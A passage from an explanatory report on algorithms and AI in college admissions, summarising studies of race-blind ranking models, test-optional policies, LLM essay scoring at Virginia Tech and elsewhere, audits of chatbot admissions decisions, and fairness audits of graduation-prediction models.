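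The fall was so large because the model had learned a strong preference from past decisions. Underrepresented applicants made up 51% of the students the university admitted that year, three times their share of the applicant pool. At a college that had given race less weight, removing race from the model would change the ranking less.

Removing race hardly changed the academic measures. Among applicants in the top pool who reported a test score, the average rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The share of the top pool that the university had admitted or waitlisted rose by two percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that removing race makes the pool less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit.

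However, both measures of merit come from the application stage. About a third of the applicants in the test year reported no score, and percentiles distinguish poorly between applicants near the top of the scale. The university's readers had also been free to consider race when they decided whom to admit or waitlist. The study has no data on how students did in their courses, the outcome Kleinberg and colleagues used to argue for race-aware models.

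The 62% fall is also a prediction about the top pool, which is read first, and the fall in admissions could be much smaller. At this university, a seasonal reader and then a member of staff read every application, whatever its rank. The ranking affects admissions only if the class fills up during the reading, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot measure how large this effect is.

### Rankings that depend on the training sample

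Lee and colleagues also asked how much an applicant's place in the top pool depended on chance. They drew a random sample with replacement from the training applications, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They trained a model on this sample, ranked the 2022–23 applicants with it, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The models differed only because of the random draws.

For each applicant, they calculated the probability that two of these models, picked at random, would agree on whether the applicant belonged in the top pool:

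self-consistency = 1 − 2 × M₀ × M₁ / (M × (M − 1))

M is the number of models, M₁ the number that put the applicant in the top pool, and M₀ the number that did not. If 500 of 1,000 models put an applicant in the top pool, the applicant's self-consistency is about 0.50. If 800 do, it is 0.68, and if 975 do, it is 0.95. Lee and colleagues called an outcome consistent if its self-consistency was at least 0.95, so at least 97.5% of the models had to give the same outcome.

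| Outcome across the 1,000 models | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top pool | 9% of applicants | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Arbitrary | 31% | 42% |

Each model's top pool held 20% of applicants, but only 9% of applicants were consistently in it across models. So more than half of the places in any one model's top pool went to people whom a noticeable share of the other models would have left out. When the models did not use race, this was true of about three quarters of the places.

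The top pool was four times as large as the group the university admitted, so many applicants near its cutoff had similar predictions. Small changes in the model moved many of them into or out of the pool. Removing race took away an input that had separated applicants clearly, which left more of them near the cutoff.

Arbitrariness fell slightly for Black applicants rather than increasing, because the models without race left them out of the top pool more consistently. Consistency is therefore not a benefit in itself. Ranking applicants by mathematics courses and test scores would avoid this kind of arbitrariness because it involves no training, but only 37% of the applicants it put in the top pool had been admitted or waitlisted.

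A college could average many models, as Lee and colleagues suggest, so that the list changes less from one training run to the next. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off would still have nearly the same score, so the college would have little reason to read one application much earlier than another.

### Why limited places make past decisions a poor guide

Lee and colleagues (2023) mention that admitting one cellist may lower the chances of the others, because an orchestra also needs other instruments. Their model scores each applicant separately, so it can't account for this. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) examines how much this matters.

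Suppose a programme has two places, and gives one to the applicant with the best English score and the other to the remaining applicant with the best mathematics score. Ana has 90 in English and 60 in mathematics, and Ben has 70 and 85. If nobody else applies, both get in. If a third person applies, one of the three is rejected, and which one depends on the third applicant's scores.

| Third applicant | English place | Mathematics place | Rejected |
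|---|---|---|---|
| Cara (English 95, mathematics 50) | Cara | Ben | Ana |
| Dan (English 60, mathematics 95) | Ana | Dan | Ben |

The programme used the same rule both times, and Ana's and Ben's files did not change. A model that scores applicants and picks the top two would have to rank Ben above Ana to match the first row and Ana above Ben to match the second. Dong and colleagues prove that such a model can reproduce a college's decisions for every pool of applicants only if the college works from a single ranked list.

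Some rules are even more sensitive. In one of their examples, a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists, and fills the remaining places with bassists because too few cellists have applied. If one more cellist applies, the outcome changes for three other applicants, because the department admits the cellist and a previously rejected violinist in place of two bassists.

The researchers tested the idea on data from New York City's high schools, many of which publish their admission rules. They selected 199 programmes and used a simulator to apply fixed rules to the actual applicants of 2021 and 2022. Because the rules did not change, any loss of accuracy had to come from changes in who applied. For each programme, they trained a model on the 2021 results and then replaced more and more of the 2021 applicants with those from 2022.

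Accuracy barely fell for programmes with a single ranked list. It fell further for those with several lists, such as separate ones for pupils with low, medium and high grades. The models also became less accurate about the 2021 applicants they had been trained on, because the new applicants changed who got in. Under invented rules with no limit on places, accuracy for the 2021 applicants stayed roughly constant.

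Even with a single list, both the models with a fixed cut-off and a version based on boosted trees did badly at schools that select by grades, because so many pupils had top grades in 2022.

College admissions are probably harder to predict than this, because a college that wants a balanced class rarely follows a single list and doesn't publish an exact rule. A past rejection may mean only that too many good computer scientists applied that year, which also affected GRADE's scores. The 2023 study tested its model on applications from the same year as the training data, so its 91.9% doesn't reflect any drop caused by changes in the applicant pool. The 2024 study did test on a later year. Errors also matter less when a model only sets the order in which applications are read than when it is used to give applicants their chance of admission.

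### Pursuing diversity without using race at UCLA

Lee and colleagues simulate a college that deletes race from its model and changes nothing else. A college may instead look for other ways to admit as many underrepresented students as before. Zitzewitz (2025) studied this response at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*. California had banned affirmative action at its public universities, starting with the class entering in 1998. In 2006, after protests over low Black enrolment, UCLA replaced its separate scores for academics, life challenges and personal qualities with a single holistic score.

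Zitzewitz assumes that a court checks for racial preference by comparing applicants whose other characteristics are the same. To pass, a college has to meet this condition:

number of underrepresented students admitted = sum of all admitted applicants' predicted chances of being underrepresented

If a college admits 4,000 people and wants 160 of them to be Black, the admitted applicants' predicted chances of being Black must average 4%. These predictions may use only characteristics that the court accepts as legitimate. Among UCLA's applicants in 2004–06, 0.4% of those who scored at least 760 in SAT mathematics were Black, compared with 9.1% of those who scored 490 to 510. The college can therefore raise the average only by favouring applicants of any race whose records resemble those of Black applicants. Those records often include lower scores.

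UCLA's decisions moved in this direction. The Black share of admitted students rose from 2.3% to 3.7%, and the share from all underrepresented groups rose by about three percentage points. But most of the changes were within racial groups. Among applicants with high test scores and disadvantaged backgrounds, the admission rate fell from 76% to 67%. Zitzewitz estimates that the new process changed five times as many decisions as simply moving places between groups would have, and was four to five times as costly.

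He also simulated what would have happened if UCLA had followed the ban strictly. The SAT then had a maximum of 2400 points.

| Simulated policy | Black share of admitted students | Average SAT score |
|---|---|---|
| No racial preference and no target | 1.8% | 2011 |
| Direct preference by race | 3.7% | 2003 |
| Strictly colour-blind preference | 3.7% | 1867 |

The colour-blind policy lost about 16 times as much as using race directly, measured on an index of everything UCLA had valued before 2006. If UCLA had not already favoured low-income applicants, the ratio would have been between seven and nine on most measures. Fryer and colleagues had estimated a ratio of about three, but they let the college use postcodes, which Zitzewitz thinks courts would reject as too close to race. The colour-blind policy also raised the Hispanic and Native American share from 15% to 26%, which a college seeking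 diversity would not count as a loss.

Cost here means distance from UCLA's earlier preferences, so someone who disagreed with those preferences would calculate it differently. The data also leave out the applicant's high school, intended major and advanced courses, which application readers could see. Like the Cornell researchers, Zitzewitz measures merit by what was in the file, not by later performance.

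The two studies are fairly consistent. In both, considering race directly made little difference to average test scores. A college that gives up its diversity goal after a ban therefore loses diversity and gains little academically. One that keeps the goal may admit a class with noticeably lower scores. That college also runs a greater legal risk, since it chooses its criteria partly because they predict race.

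### When dropping tests helps or hurts

Some colleges may respond to the ruling by dropping test requirements for good. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2026) shows that this can raise or lower a disadvantaged group's share of places. Tests give the college information about applicants, but some people who would do well never take one and so can't apply.

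In their model, two groups have the same distribution of skill. The college sees several imperfect measures of it and knows how biased each measure is, so it can correct for bias. It can't correct for imprecision. If it knows little about an applicant, its best estimate stays close to the average. The estimates for a group spread out according to this formula:

variance of estimates = variance of true skill × P / (1 + P)

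P is the total precision of the information about the group, relative to how much skill varies. A selective college admits applicants whose estimated skill is far above the average, so it admits fewer from a group it knows less about.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and the college has places for 20% of all applicants. Grades and letters give a precision of 2 for group A, whose schools the college knows well, and 0.5 for group B. A test adds 1 to the precision for each group. Everyone in group A can take the test, but some members of group B may not be able to.

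| Members of group B who can take the test | Group B's share of places with the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 40% |
| 90% | 44% | 40% |
| Two thirds | 38% | 40% |

If few members of group B face barriers to taking the test, dropping it hurts the group, because the college can no longer identify the group's strongest members. If a third of the group can't take the test, dropping it helps slightly. Garg and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold at which dropping the test starts to help, and that it depends on how informative the rest of the application is. In their simulations with data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping tests improved academic merit, diversity and fairness to individuals in some realistic cases and worsened all three in others.

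Garg and colleagues model a college that knows each applicant's group and uses it to interpret the application. Since 2023, a college may not do this with race, though it can still judge scores against what an applicant's school offers. They also find that a college's best policy depends on whether its competitors require the test, so evidence from one university may not apply to another.

Zitzewitz's simulations suggest that removing test scores would nearly double the losses from colour-blind preferences. In the 2023 study by Lee and colleagues, adding test scores barely improved the model, but it was predicting application readers' decisions rather than applicants' skill.

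### Enrolment after the bans

California has the longest record of admissions under a ban. Admissions of underrepresented applicants fell at every University of California campus, most sharply at Berkeley and UCLA, according to *The impact of Proposition 209 and access-oriented UC admissions policies*, a policy brief on the university's website. The university later guaranteed places to the top 4% of pupils at each high school. The guarantee raised Black and Hispanic enrolment by about 7% or 8% at the Irvine, Davis and Santa Barbara campuses, while affirmative action had raised it by 20% across the university, according to Science News' *California’s long-standing affirmative action ban hints at what’s to come*. Many pupils who qualify under such a plan are neither Black nor Hispanic.

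Lee and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in the first results after the national ban, many selective colleges had enrolled fewer underrepresented students, some far fewer, while others had seen no decline. These results differed from their simulation, and they suggest this may be partly because applicants can describe their background in essays and colleges can give more weight to family income.

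## AI readers of application essays at Virginia Tech and elsewhere

GRADE, the Texas system for doctoral applications, did not use applicants' statements because they did not improve its predictions. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now score whole essays, and some colleges have begun to use them. Virginia Tech has described its system in more detail than most.

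### How Virginia Tech scores an essay

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Until 2025, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third person read it if their scores differed by more than four points. For the application cycle that opened in August 2025, Virginia Tech (2025) announced a new procedure:

1. A member of the admissions team scores the essay.
2. An AI model scores the same essay.
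3. If the two scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads it.
4. Admissions staff decide whether to admit the applicant.

An essay with scores of 8 and 10 therefore needs no further reading, while one with scores of 7 and 10 does. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the model's role is to confirm the human score, not replace it. This suggests that the human score stands when the two scores are close, although the university doesn't say so outright.

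A team led by Louis Hickman, a psychologist at the university, spent three years developing and testing the model. According to Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment management, the team trained a large language model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). Like GRADE, the model therefore learned from earlier readers' judgements, but it predicts an essay score instead of an admission decision.

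The university adopted the model to save time. It received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2% more than the year before, for about 7,000 places. Even with 200 essay readers, it was sending out decisions later each year. The model can score about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a person takes about two minutes per essay. Espinoza estimated that the university would save at least 8,000 hours and could announce decisions in late January, a month earlier than usual. The university also made its early deadline two weeks earlier, which may partly explain the earlier decisions.

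The estimate of 8,000 hours is roughly the time needed to read every essay once (57,622 applicants × 4 essays × 2 minutes is about 7,700 hours). The actual saving also depends on how often the human and AI scores disagree. If individual readers' scores vary around the average reader's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the model always gives that average, two people would differ by more than four points on about 6% of essays, and a person and the model would differ by more than two points on about 18%. Human readings per essay would then fall from 2.06 to 1.18, saving about 6,700 hours.

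The lower threshold catches more cases in which one reader is unusually harsh or generous, but not a bias that the model shares with the reader. If past readers typically scored essays about after-school tutoring two points too low, the model would learn to do the same, and its score would appear to confirm the next reader's low score. As at St George's, applicants would also be less likely to get a reader without the bias.

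Virginia Tech says its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but neither the announcement nor the FAQs give any figures, and no results from the first cycle appear to be public. *Admissions in the Age of AI* (Espinoza and Pacheco, 2026), a conference session scheduled for April 2026, offered lessons from building the system, but its published description contains no data. The most useful figures would be how often the two scores differed by more than two points in each group of applicants, and whether the second reader then agreed with the person or the model.

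Some current students disliked the plan. One told WSLS (2025), a local broadcaster, that applying to college is very personal and that a human reader adds an element of understanding. The university replied that scoring decisions are made "by people and people alone". That is true of the admission decision, but the model's score determines whether a second person reads the essay.

### Writing mechanics in North Carolina and interviews at Caltech

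The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used AI to evaluate the grammar and writing style of applicants' essays, its student newspaper reported in January 2025. Applicants, parents and students complained, Gecker writes, and the university updated its admissions website. The university now says on the site that AI programs provide "data points" about the Common App essay and school transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application comprehensively.

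Grammar is easier to score consistently than the content of an essay, but it may be less relevant to what a college wants to know. A low grammar score could mean that the applicant learned English recently or had nobody to proofread the essay. Chatbots also correct grammar well, so a high score no longer shows that applicants can write correctly on their own.

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) uses AI to ask questions instead of giving scores. Applicants who submit a research project upload it to a chatbot, which interviews them about it on video, and faculty members review the recording. Ashley Pallie, Caltech's admissions director, told Gecker that the interview is a "gauge of authenticity". It helps the faculty judge whether applicants understand and enjoy the research they submitted.

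A live conversation is harder to prepare with a chatbot or a paid consultant than an essay is. But it also shows qualities that a written project does not, such as confidence on camera and fluency in spoken English. An applicant who understands the research but speaks hesitantly may seem less enthusiastic than one who has practised interviews.

### What essays reveal about family income

Colleges often treat essays as a counterweight to test scores, which tend to be higher for applicants from richer families. In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021) tested whether essays are less closely related to income than test scores are. They analysed 238,892 essays by 59,723 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016.

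The researchers measured the content and style of each applicant's essays. To measure content, they used a computer program to sort words that often appear together into 70 topics and estimate how much of each topic the essays contained. To measure style, they used software that counts 89 features, such as commas, long words and pronouns. They then calculated how much of the variation in family income and SAT scores each set of measures could predict.

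| Used for the prediction | Variation in family income explained | Variation in SAT scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 12% | – |
| Essay content | 16% | 49% |
| Essay style | 13% | 44% |
| Content and style together | 17% | 53% |

Applicants from richer families wrote more about topics the researchers labelled "seeking answers" and "human nature", while those from poorer families wrote more about tutoring groups, time management and educational opportunities. Essays also predicted SAT scores among applicants with similar incomes, so income does not fully explain the link between essays and scores.

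The comparison with the SAT is somewhat uneven because the SAT supplies one number, or two if reading and mathematics count separately, while the researchers could choose the combination of 70 topics that best predicted income. An admissions reader's score need not follow that combination. Alvero and colleagues did not have readers' scores or admission decisions, so their study shows that essays contain information about income but does not show that colleges reward it. Still, a model given the full text could detect this information even if the college withholds the applicant's income.

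### Scoring personal qualities

In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) built a model that gives essays scores that have little relation to applicants' backgrounds. Their co-author Hickman leads the Virginia Tech team. They used 309,594 Common App applications from 2008–09, each of which described an activity or job in up to 150 words.

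Research assistants and 36 admissions officers read 3,131 of these essays and marked which of seven qualities each one showed: prosocial purpose (wanting to help others), leadership, teamwork, learning, perseverance, intrinsic motivation and goal pursuit. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, an early language model, to estimate the probability that a rater would find each quality. They trained one set of models on the assistants' ratings and another on the officers'.

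The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with the assistants' ratings and 0.62 with the officers', where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The average correlation between officers was only 0.28. A model's scores can match officers' ratings better than those ratings match one another because the model learns what the officers' judgements have in common rather than each officer's peculiarities. The models were least accurate on the qualities that people also found hardest to rate consistently, such as goal pursuit.

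The researchers compared groups in three ways:

- **Accuracy.** The average correlation with the assistants' ratings was 0.74 for women and 0.73 for men. Across all the demographic comparisons, accuracy differed between groups in 13% of cases for the assistants' models and 9% for the officers'. About half of these differences favoured the disadvantaged group.
- **Average scores.** On average, the groups' scores differed by 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for standardized tests. The main exception was that women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men on prosocial purpose, and human raters also rated them higher.
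- **Prediction of graduation.** The scores predicted graduation equally well in every group, while test scores did not.

However, the scores did not predict graduation well in any group. Given a random graduate and a random non-graduate, the officers' models ranked the graduate higher about 58% of the time, while chance would give 50%. A model the researchers trained directly on graduation, using the same essays, did so 63% of the time. Colleges may value personal qualities for other reasons, but these scores add little to a forecast of who will graduate.

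Lira and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Alvero and colleagues because personal qualities are spread more evenly across groups than essay topics are. One applicant may show perseverance by caring for a sibling and another by training for a rowing team. A model that recognises perseverance in both can ignore much of what the activities reveal about income. The human ratings also hardly differed by group, so the models had little bias to learn. If a college's readers favoured essays about rowing, a model trained on their ratings would learn that bias.

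The study also found that the models could miss the meaning of a sentence. They gave "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" an extremely high score for prosocial purpose. Lira and colleagues recommend that colleges use such models to assist human judgement, not replace it. Newer language models are much less likely to make this mistake, but colleges still need to check for others.

### An audit with artificial applicants

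RoBERTa learned from thousands of human ratings. A college could instead ask a general-purpose chatbot to decide on an application, without training it on the college's own records. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) tested how such models treat applicants from richer and poorer families.

The researchers created 30,000 artificial applicants with characteristics that roughly matched published Common App and College Board statistics. Each profile contained grades, an SAT score, activities, the type of high school and a postcode. It also stated whether the applicant qualified for a low-income fee waiver and whether they would be the first in their family to attend college. The researchers gave the profiles to four openly available models, Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and told each model to act as an admissions committee member at one of 60 real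 colleges. In most of the roughly five million prompts, they asked only for "admit" or "reject". In about 240,000, they also asked for a short explanation.

Academic performance and signs of low income both affected every model's decisions. Among applicants with similar academic records, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.9 and 5.9 when the prompt did not state the college's exact acceptance rate. This would raise a 10% chance of admission to between 17% and 39%. The models were also more likely to admit applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college. But they were slightly more likely to admit applicants from richer postcodes and private schools, so they seem to have responded mainly to explicit statements of disadvantage.

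The models differed greatly in how many applicants they admitted. When the researchers didn't ask the models to explain their decisions, Llama rejected nearly everyone, while Mistral admitted at least 40% of applicants even to colleges that accept fewer than 15%. Llama admitted applicants at more plausible rates when the researchers asked for explanations, so a small change in the prompt could change an applicant's result.

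The evidence is mixed on whether explanations strengthen the preference for low-income applicants. The paper's abstract says they do, and the models often reversed rejections of such applicants after explaining their reasoning. But the statistical analysis shows that fee waivers and first-generation status generally affected decisions less when the models had to explain those decisions.

Nghiem and colleagues warn against concluding that language models make admissions fairer or that they discriminate against the rich. The profiles contained no essays, so the audit is weak evidence of how the models would score writing. The models also made decisions themselves, which Virginia Tech does not allow. All four models date from 2024 and were small even then, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Colleges can now use far more capable models, and nobody appears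 to have repeated the audit with them.

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared language models with older essay-scoring software. Both gave English learners different scores than human raters did, although the gaps were larger overall for the older software. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had a language model grade application essays on seven qualities, including grammar, clarity and leadership. They weighted the grades to match admissions officers' ratings, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with those ratings. They aimed to measure how essays had changed, not to audit the model for bias.

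### When applicants use AI to write

Isley and colleagues studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays, and from 2023 applicants had to certify that they had not used generative AI. The researchers used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to find AI writing, and counted only essays that it classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written.

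The detector flagged almost nobody in the three admissions cycles before applicants could make much use of ChatGPT. In 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants (69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones). These figures probably understate AI use, because such detectors are designed to avoid false accusations and so miss some AI writing.

Application essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially those by international applicants. Grammar, style and clarity improved a lot, while qualities such as leadership and commitment to public service improved less. A score for writing mechanics, like the one reported in North Carolina, therefore measures the part of an essay that AI has changed most.

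Applicants who used AI were less likely to get in. After adjusting for hundreds of other facts about applicants, the researchers estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points in 2023 and 2024. The average user submitted 2.3 such essays, for a total loss of about 3.5 points. Compared with applicants whose essays were equally good, the loss was about 6 points. AI users may differ from others in ways the data do not show, so these estimates do not prove that AI use caused the lower admission rate.

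An experiment with the programme's admissions officers offers a likely explanation. Five officers rated up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written, and guessed which ones AI had written. They did better than chance, but according to the detector, about a third of the essays they suspected were human-written. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. After also accounting for suspicion, the researchers detected no difference in ratings between AI-written and human-written essays. An honest applicant whose style resembles a chatbot's may therefore be marked down as much as someone who broke the rule.

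The penalty may also be larger for poorer applicants. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, analysed 81,663 applications to a selective university from 2020 to 2024. They estimated that in the 2023–24 cycle, AI wrote about 10% of the text in essays by applicants with fee waivers and 8% in essays by others. Among applicants with similar credentials, submitting an essay estimated to be 13% AI text was associated with 22% lower odds of admission for those with fee waivers and 11% lower odds for the rest.

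The difference between the two groups looks smaller in percentage points. That year, the university admitted or waitlisted 12.3% of applicants with fee waivers and 26.3% of the others. At these rates, both reductions in odds amount to a little over two percentage points, which is a fifth of the average chance for applicants with fee waivers and less than a tenth for the others.

Lee and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference. Other things changed at the same time, including the law on race-conscious admissions. Poorer applicants who used AI also wrote shorter essays with less varied vocabulary, and length may explain up to a quarter of the difference in penalties. These applicants may have had less help editing the chatbot's text, while richer applicants could ask a tutor to make it sound more personal.

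AI use can also hide the differences that Alvero and colleagues found. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) used models that predict an applicant's background from an essay and tested them on essays written by chatbots. The models attributed 74% to 90% of these essays to applicants with college-educated parents, compared with about half of real applicants. An applicant whose parents did not attend college can now easily submit an essay that resembles those of more privileged applicants, but it may reveal less about the applicant's own life. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found in randomised trials that AI help makes people's writing more alike and can change the opinions they express.

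In Friedler and colleagues' terms, AI has weakened the link between the essay, which a college can observe, and the ability or character it wants to know about. This affects both AI scorers and human readers. Before 2023, a clear, well-organised essay was good evidence that the applicant could write one. A model trained on essays from that period would still give such an essay a high score, although the evidence is now weaker. A human reader who suspected the applicant had used AI might give it a low score. In a system like Virginia Tech's, the essay would then go to a second person, and the outcome could depend on whether that person shared the suspicion.

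Colleges could respond by checking essays for AI, asking applicants to write under supervision, or giving essays less weight. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results. Georgia Tech dropped its additional essays in August 2026, after the University of Georgia had done the same, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays* (2026). Georgia Tech said it wanted to simplify the application and did not mention AI as a reason.

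### How widely colleges use AI readers

Admissions departments across the United States are turning to AI for help evaluating essays and transcripts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026). But the National Association for College Admission Counseling told Gecker that it is hard to gauge how many colleges do this because the practice is so new, and some colleges prefer not to discuss it. Espinoza said several colleges were interested in Virginia Tech's model but were waiting to see how the public reacted.

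Many of the known uses of AI in admissions are clerical. Georgia Tech introduced a tool that enters transfer students' courses into its database, and began testing another that finds low-income students who may not know they qualify for federal grants. Stony Brook University in New York has tested summaries of essays and recommendation letters that point out circumstances such as an illness or a parent's death. A summary doesn't score the applicant, but it can affect a decision if it leaves out something important and the admissions officer doesn't read the original.

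In autumn 2025, the association added a section on AI to its ethics guide, urging colleges to use the technology in line with values such as transparency and fairness. On 7 September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, to examine how colleges use AI in admissions and scholarship selection, how common this is, and how they check that the results are accurate and impartial. The committee also asked what methods colleges use to deal with applicants' use of AI and how well those methods work. In its letter, the committee noted that some colleges have publicly said AI only supplements human review, but it also cited reports that some use AI, or are considering using it, to make final admission decisions.

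## Audits of models that predict who will earn a degree

A college can later check a graduation prediction against whether the student earned a degree. Two groups of researchers have audited such predictions by race, one using a national survey and the other using records from Virginia's community colleges. Both built their own models from data that colleges commonly hold, so their results describe typical models rather than any particular product.

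### A national sample of students

In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) used a federal survey of 15,244 students who were in tenth grade in 2002. They predicted which of those who later attended a four-year college would have a bachelor's degree eight years after their expected high school graduation. The 27 inputs covered students' backgrounds, grades, high schools and preparation for college. Gándara and Anahideh (2025) report in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* that the inputs included first-year college grades. A college therefore could not use exactly this model to choose applicants.

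The researchers compared four common methods: a decision tree, a random forest, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes. They trained each on 80% of the students, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 30 random splits. Each method was right about 77% of the time. The table gives the random forest's results.

| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
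|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

Some of these differences follow from the groups' unequal base rates, but the model also exaggerated the gap in graduation rates. White students' graduation rate was 16 percentage points higher than Black students', and the model predicted a gap of 24 points. It would therefore fail Yeom and Tschantz's test even if the whole recorded gap were real. Most of the exaggeration came from predicting graduation rates that were too high for white and Asian students, since the predictions for Black and Hispanic students were close to their actual rates.

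Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. This is true among graduates, since the model more often wrongly predicted that Black and Hispanic graduates would fail, but it is not clearly true among all students. The error rates and graduation rates together imply that the model's predictions were correct for 73% of white students, 75% of Black students, and 76% of Hispanic and Asian students. The 2025 article gives slightly different error rates, which would make accuracy lowest for Black students, at 72%. The groups differ much more in the kind of error than in the number of errors. For white students, the model did hardly better than predicting that everyone would graduate.

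The results for smaller groups also varied more from one random split to the next. A college that trained such a model once could get a noticeably better or worse result for its Black students by chance.

### Four attempts to narrow the gaps

Gándara and colleagues then tested four methods for reducing bias. Two change the data before training, and two change the training itself.

Reweighting changes how much each student counts so that race and graduation are unrelated in the weighted data. Suppose 70% of all students graduate but only 56% of Black students do. Each Black graduate then counts as 0.70 / 0.56 = 1.25 students, and each Black non-graduate as 0.30 / 0.44 = 0.68. Reweighting barely reduced the bias, so the researchers infer that a shortage of successful Black and Hispanic students in the data is not a main source of it.

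The disparate impact remover adjusts the other inputs, such as native language and family composition, until their distributions overlap across groups and no longer reveal a student's race. It reduced the bias against Black students in particular but did not equalise predicted success rates for every group.

Exponentiated gradient reduction trains the model repeatedly, reweighting the students each time to bring it closer to a chosen fairness measure. It was the most effective of the four and narrowed the gaps on every measure, though it closed none of them. Gándara and Anahideh report that methods of this kind cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%, well below the original 12% for white graduates. A model can also reach such a low figure by predicting success for almost everyone, which would make it useless for finding students who need help. A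 college would therefore also have to check how many students the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

The meta fair classifier uses a second model to correct the first one's predictions. It narrowed the gaps in error rates but not in predicted success rates, and its results varied more between splits of the data. It also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while the other methods lowered it by one or two points. This gain is surprising because fairness requirements usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Other researchers should reproduce it before a college relies on it.

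All four methods required the researchers to divide students into a privileged group (white and Asian) and an unprivileged one (everyone else). A method can narrow the gap between these two groups and still leave Black students worse off than Hispanic students.

### Virginia's community colleges

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, audited models for choosing which enrolled students should get extra advising or tutoring. They built two logistic regression models with records from Virginia's community college system and left race out of both.

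| | Course completion | Degree completion |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | A grade of C or better | A degree or certificate within six years |
| Records | 5.2 million course enrolments, 2014–2019 | About 386,000 students who first enrolled in 2007–2013 |
| Inputs | 287 | 294 |
| Success rate, white students | 79.8% | 39.2% |
| Success rate, Black students | 69.4% | 22.4% |

The researchers trained each model on earlier students and tested it on later ones. For the degree model, they also cut off each student's record at a random point, because a college has only a term or two of data on many of its current students.

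An audit of calibration found that Black students did worse than white students with similar scores. If a college flagged the 30% of course enrolments with the lowest scores, 53.8% of the flagged white students would pass with a C or better, compared with 47.2% of the flagged Black students. The model overestimated Black students' chances of success, so some of them would miss out on help that went to white students at lower risk.

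To measure how many, Bird and colleagues simulated an unbiased selection:

1. Flag everyone whose score is below the cut-off.
2. If the flagged Black students succeed less often than the flagged white students, add the unflagged Black student with the lowest score and drop the flagged white student with the highest.
3. Repeat until the flagged students in both groups succeed equally often.

With the lowest tenth of course scores flagged, the corrected selection added 23.3% more Black students and removed 14% of the white students. Each swap replaces one white student with one Black student, so in a flagged group of 100 Black and 166 white students, about 23 white students would be replaced. The share of all Black students flagged would rise from 14.1% to 17.3%. The original model missed nearly one in five of the Black students whom the corrected selection would help.

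The course model's bias was about the same at every cut-off, but the degree model's was concentrated among the students with the lowest scores. Correcting the degree model's bias would increase the number of Black students flagged by more than 20% if the college flagged the lowest fifth, but by only 4.4% if it flagged the lower half. In the working paper, this bias is nearly four times as large in the lowest tenth as in the lower half. The journal version, *Are algorithms biased in education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2025), puts it at over five times as large and reports the reverse pattern for the course model.

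The simulation may overstate the bias because it compares averages. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model flags students with scores of 20% and 40%, and most of the flagged Black students have 20% while most of the flagged white students have 40%. The flagged Black students will succeed less often, so the simulation will start swapping even though every score is correct. This matters less for the course model, where Black students also did worse than white students with similar scores. The evidence of bias in the degree model is weaker. Among the 30% of students with the lowest scores, 3.4% of Black students and 4.1% of white students completed a degree, so nearly everyone the college flagged would need help.

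### Opposite answers from the same model

The Virginia course model appears biased in the other direction when judged by its error rates. With a cut-off at the average success rate, it wrongly predicted success for 48% of the white students and 40% of the Black students who did not complete a course. Among students it predicted would fail, 51% of white students and 44% of Black students succeeded. A college might conclude from these figures that Black students were already more likely to get help when they needed it.

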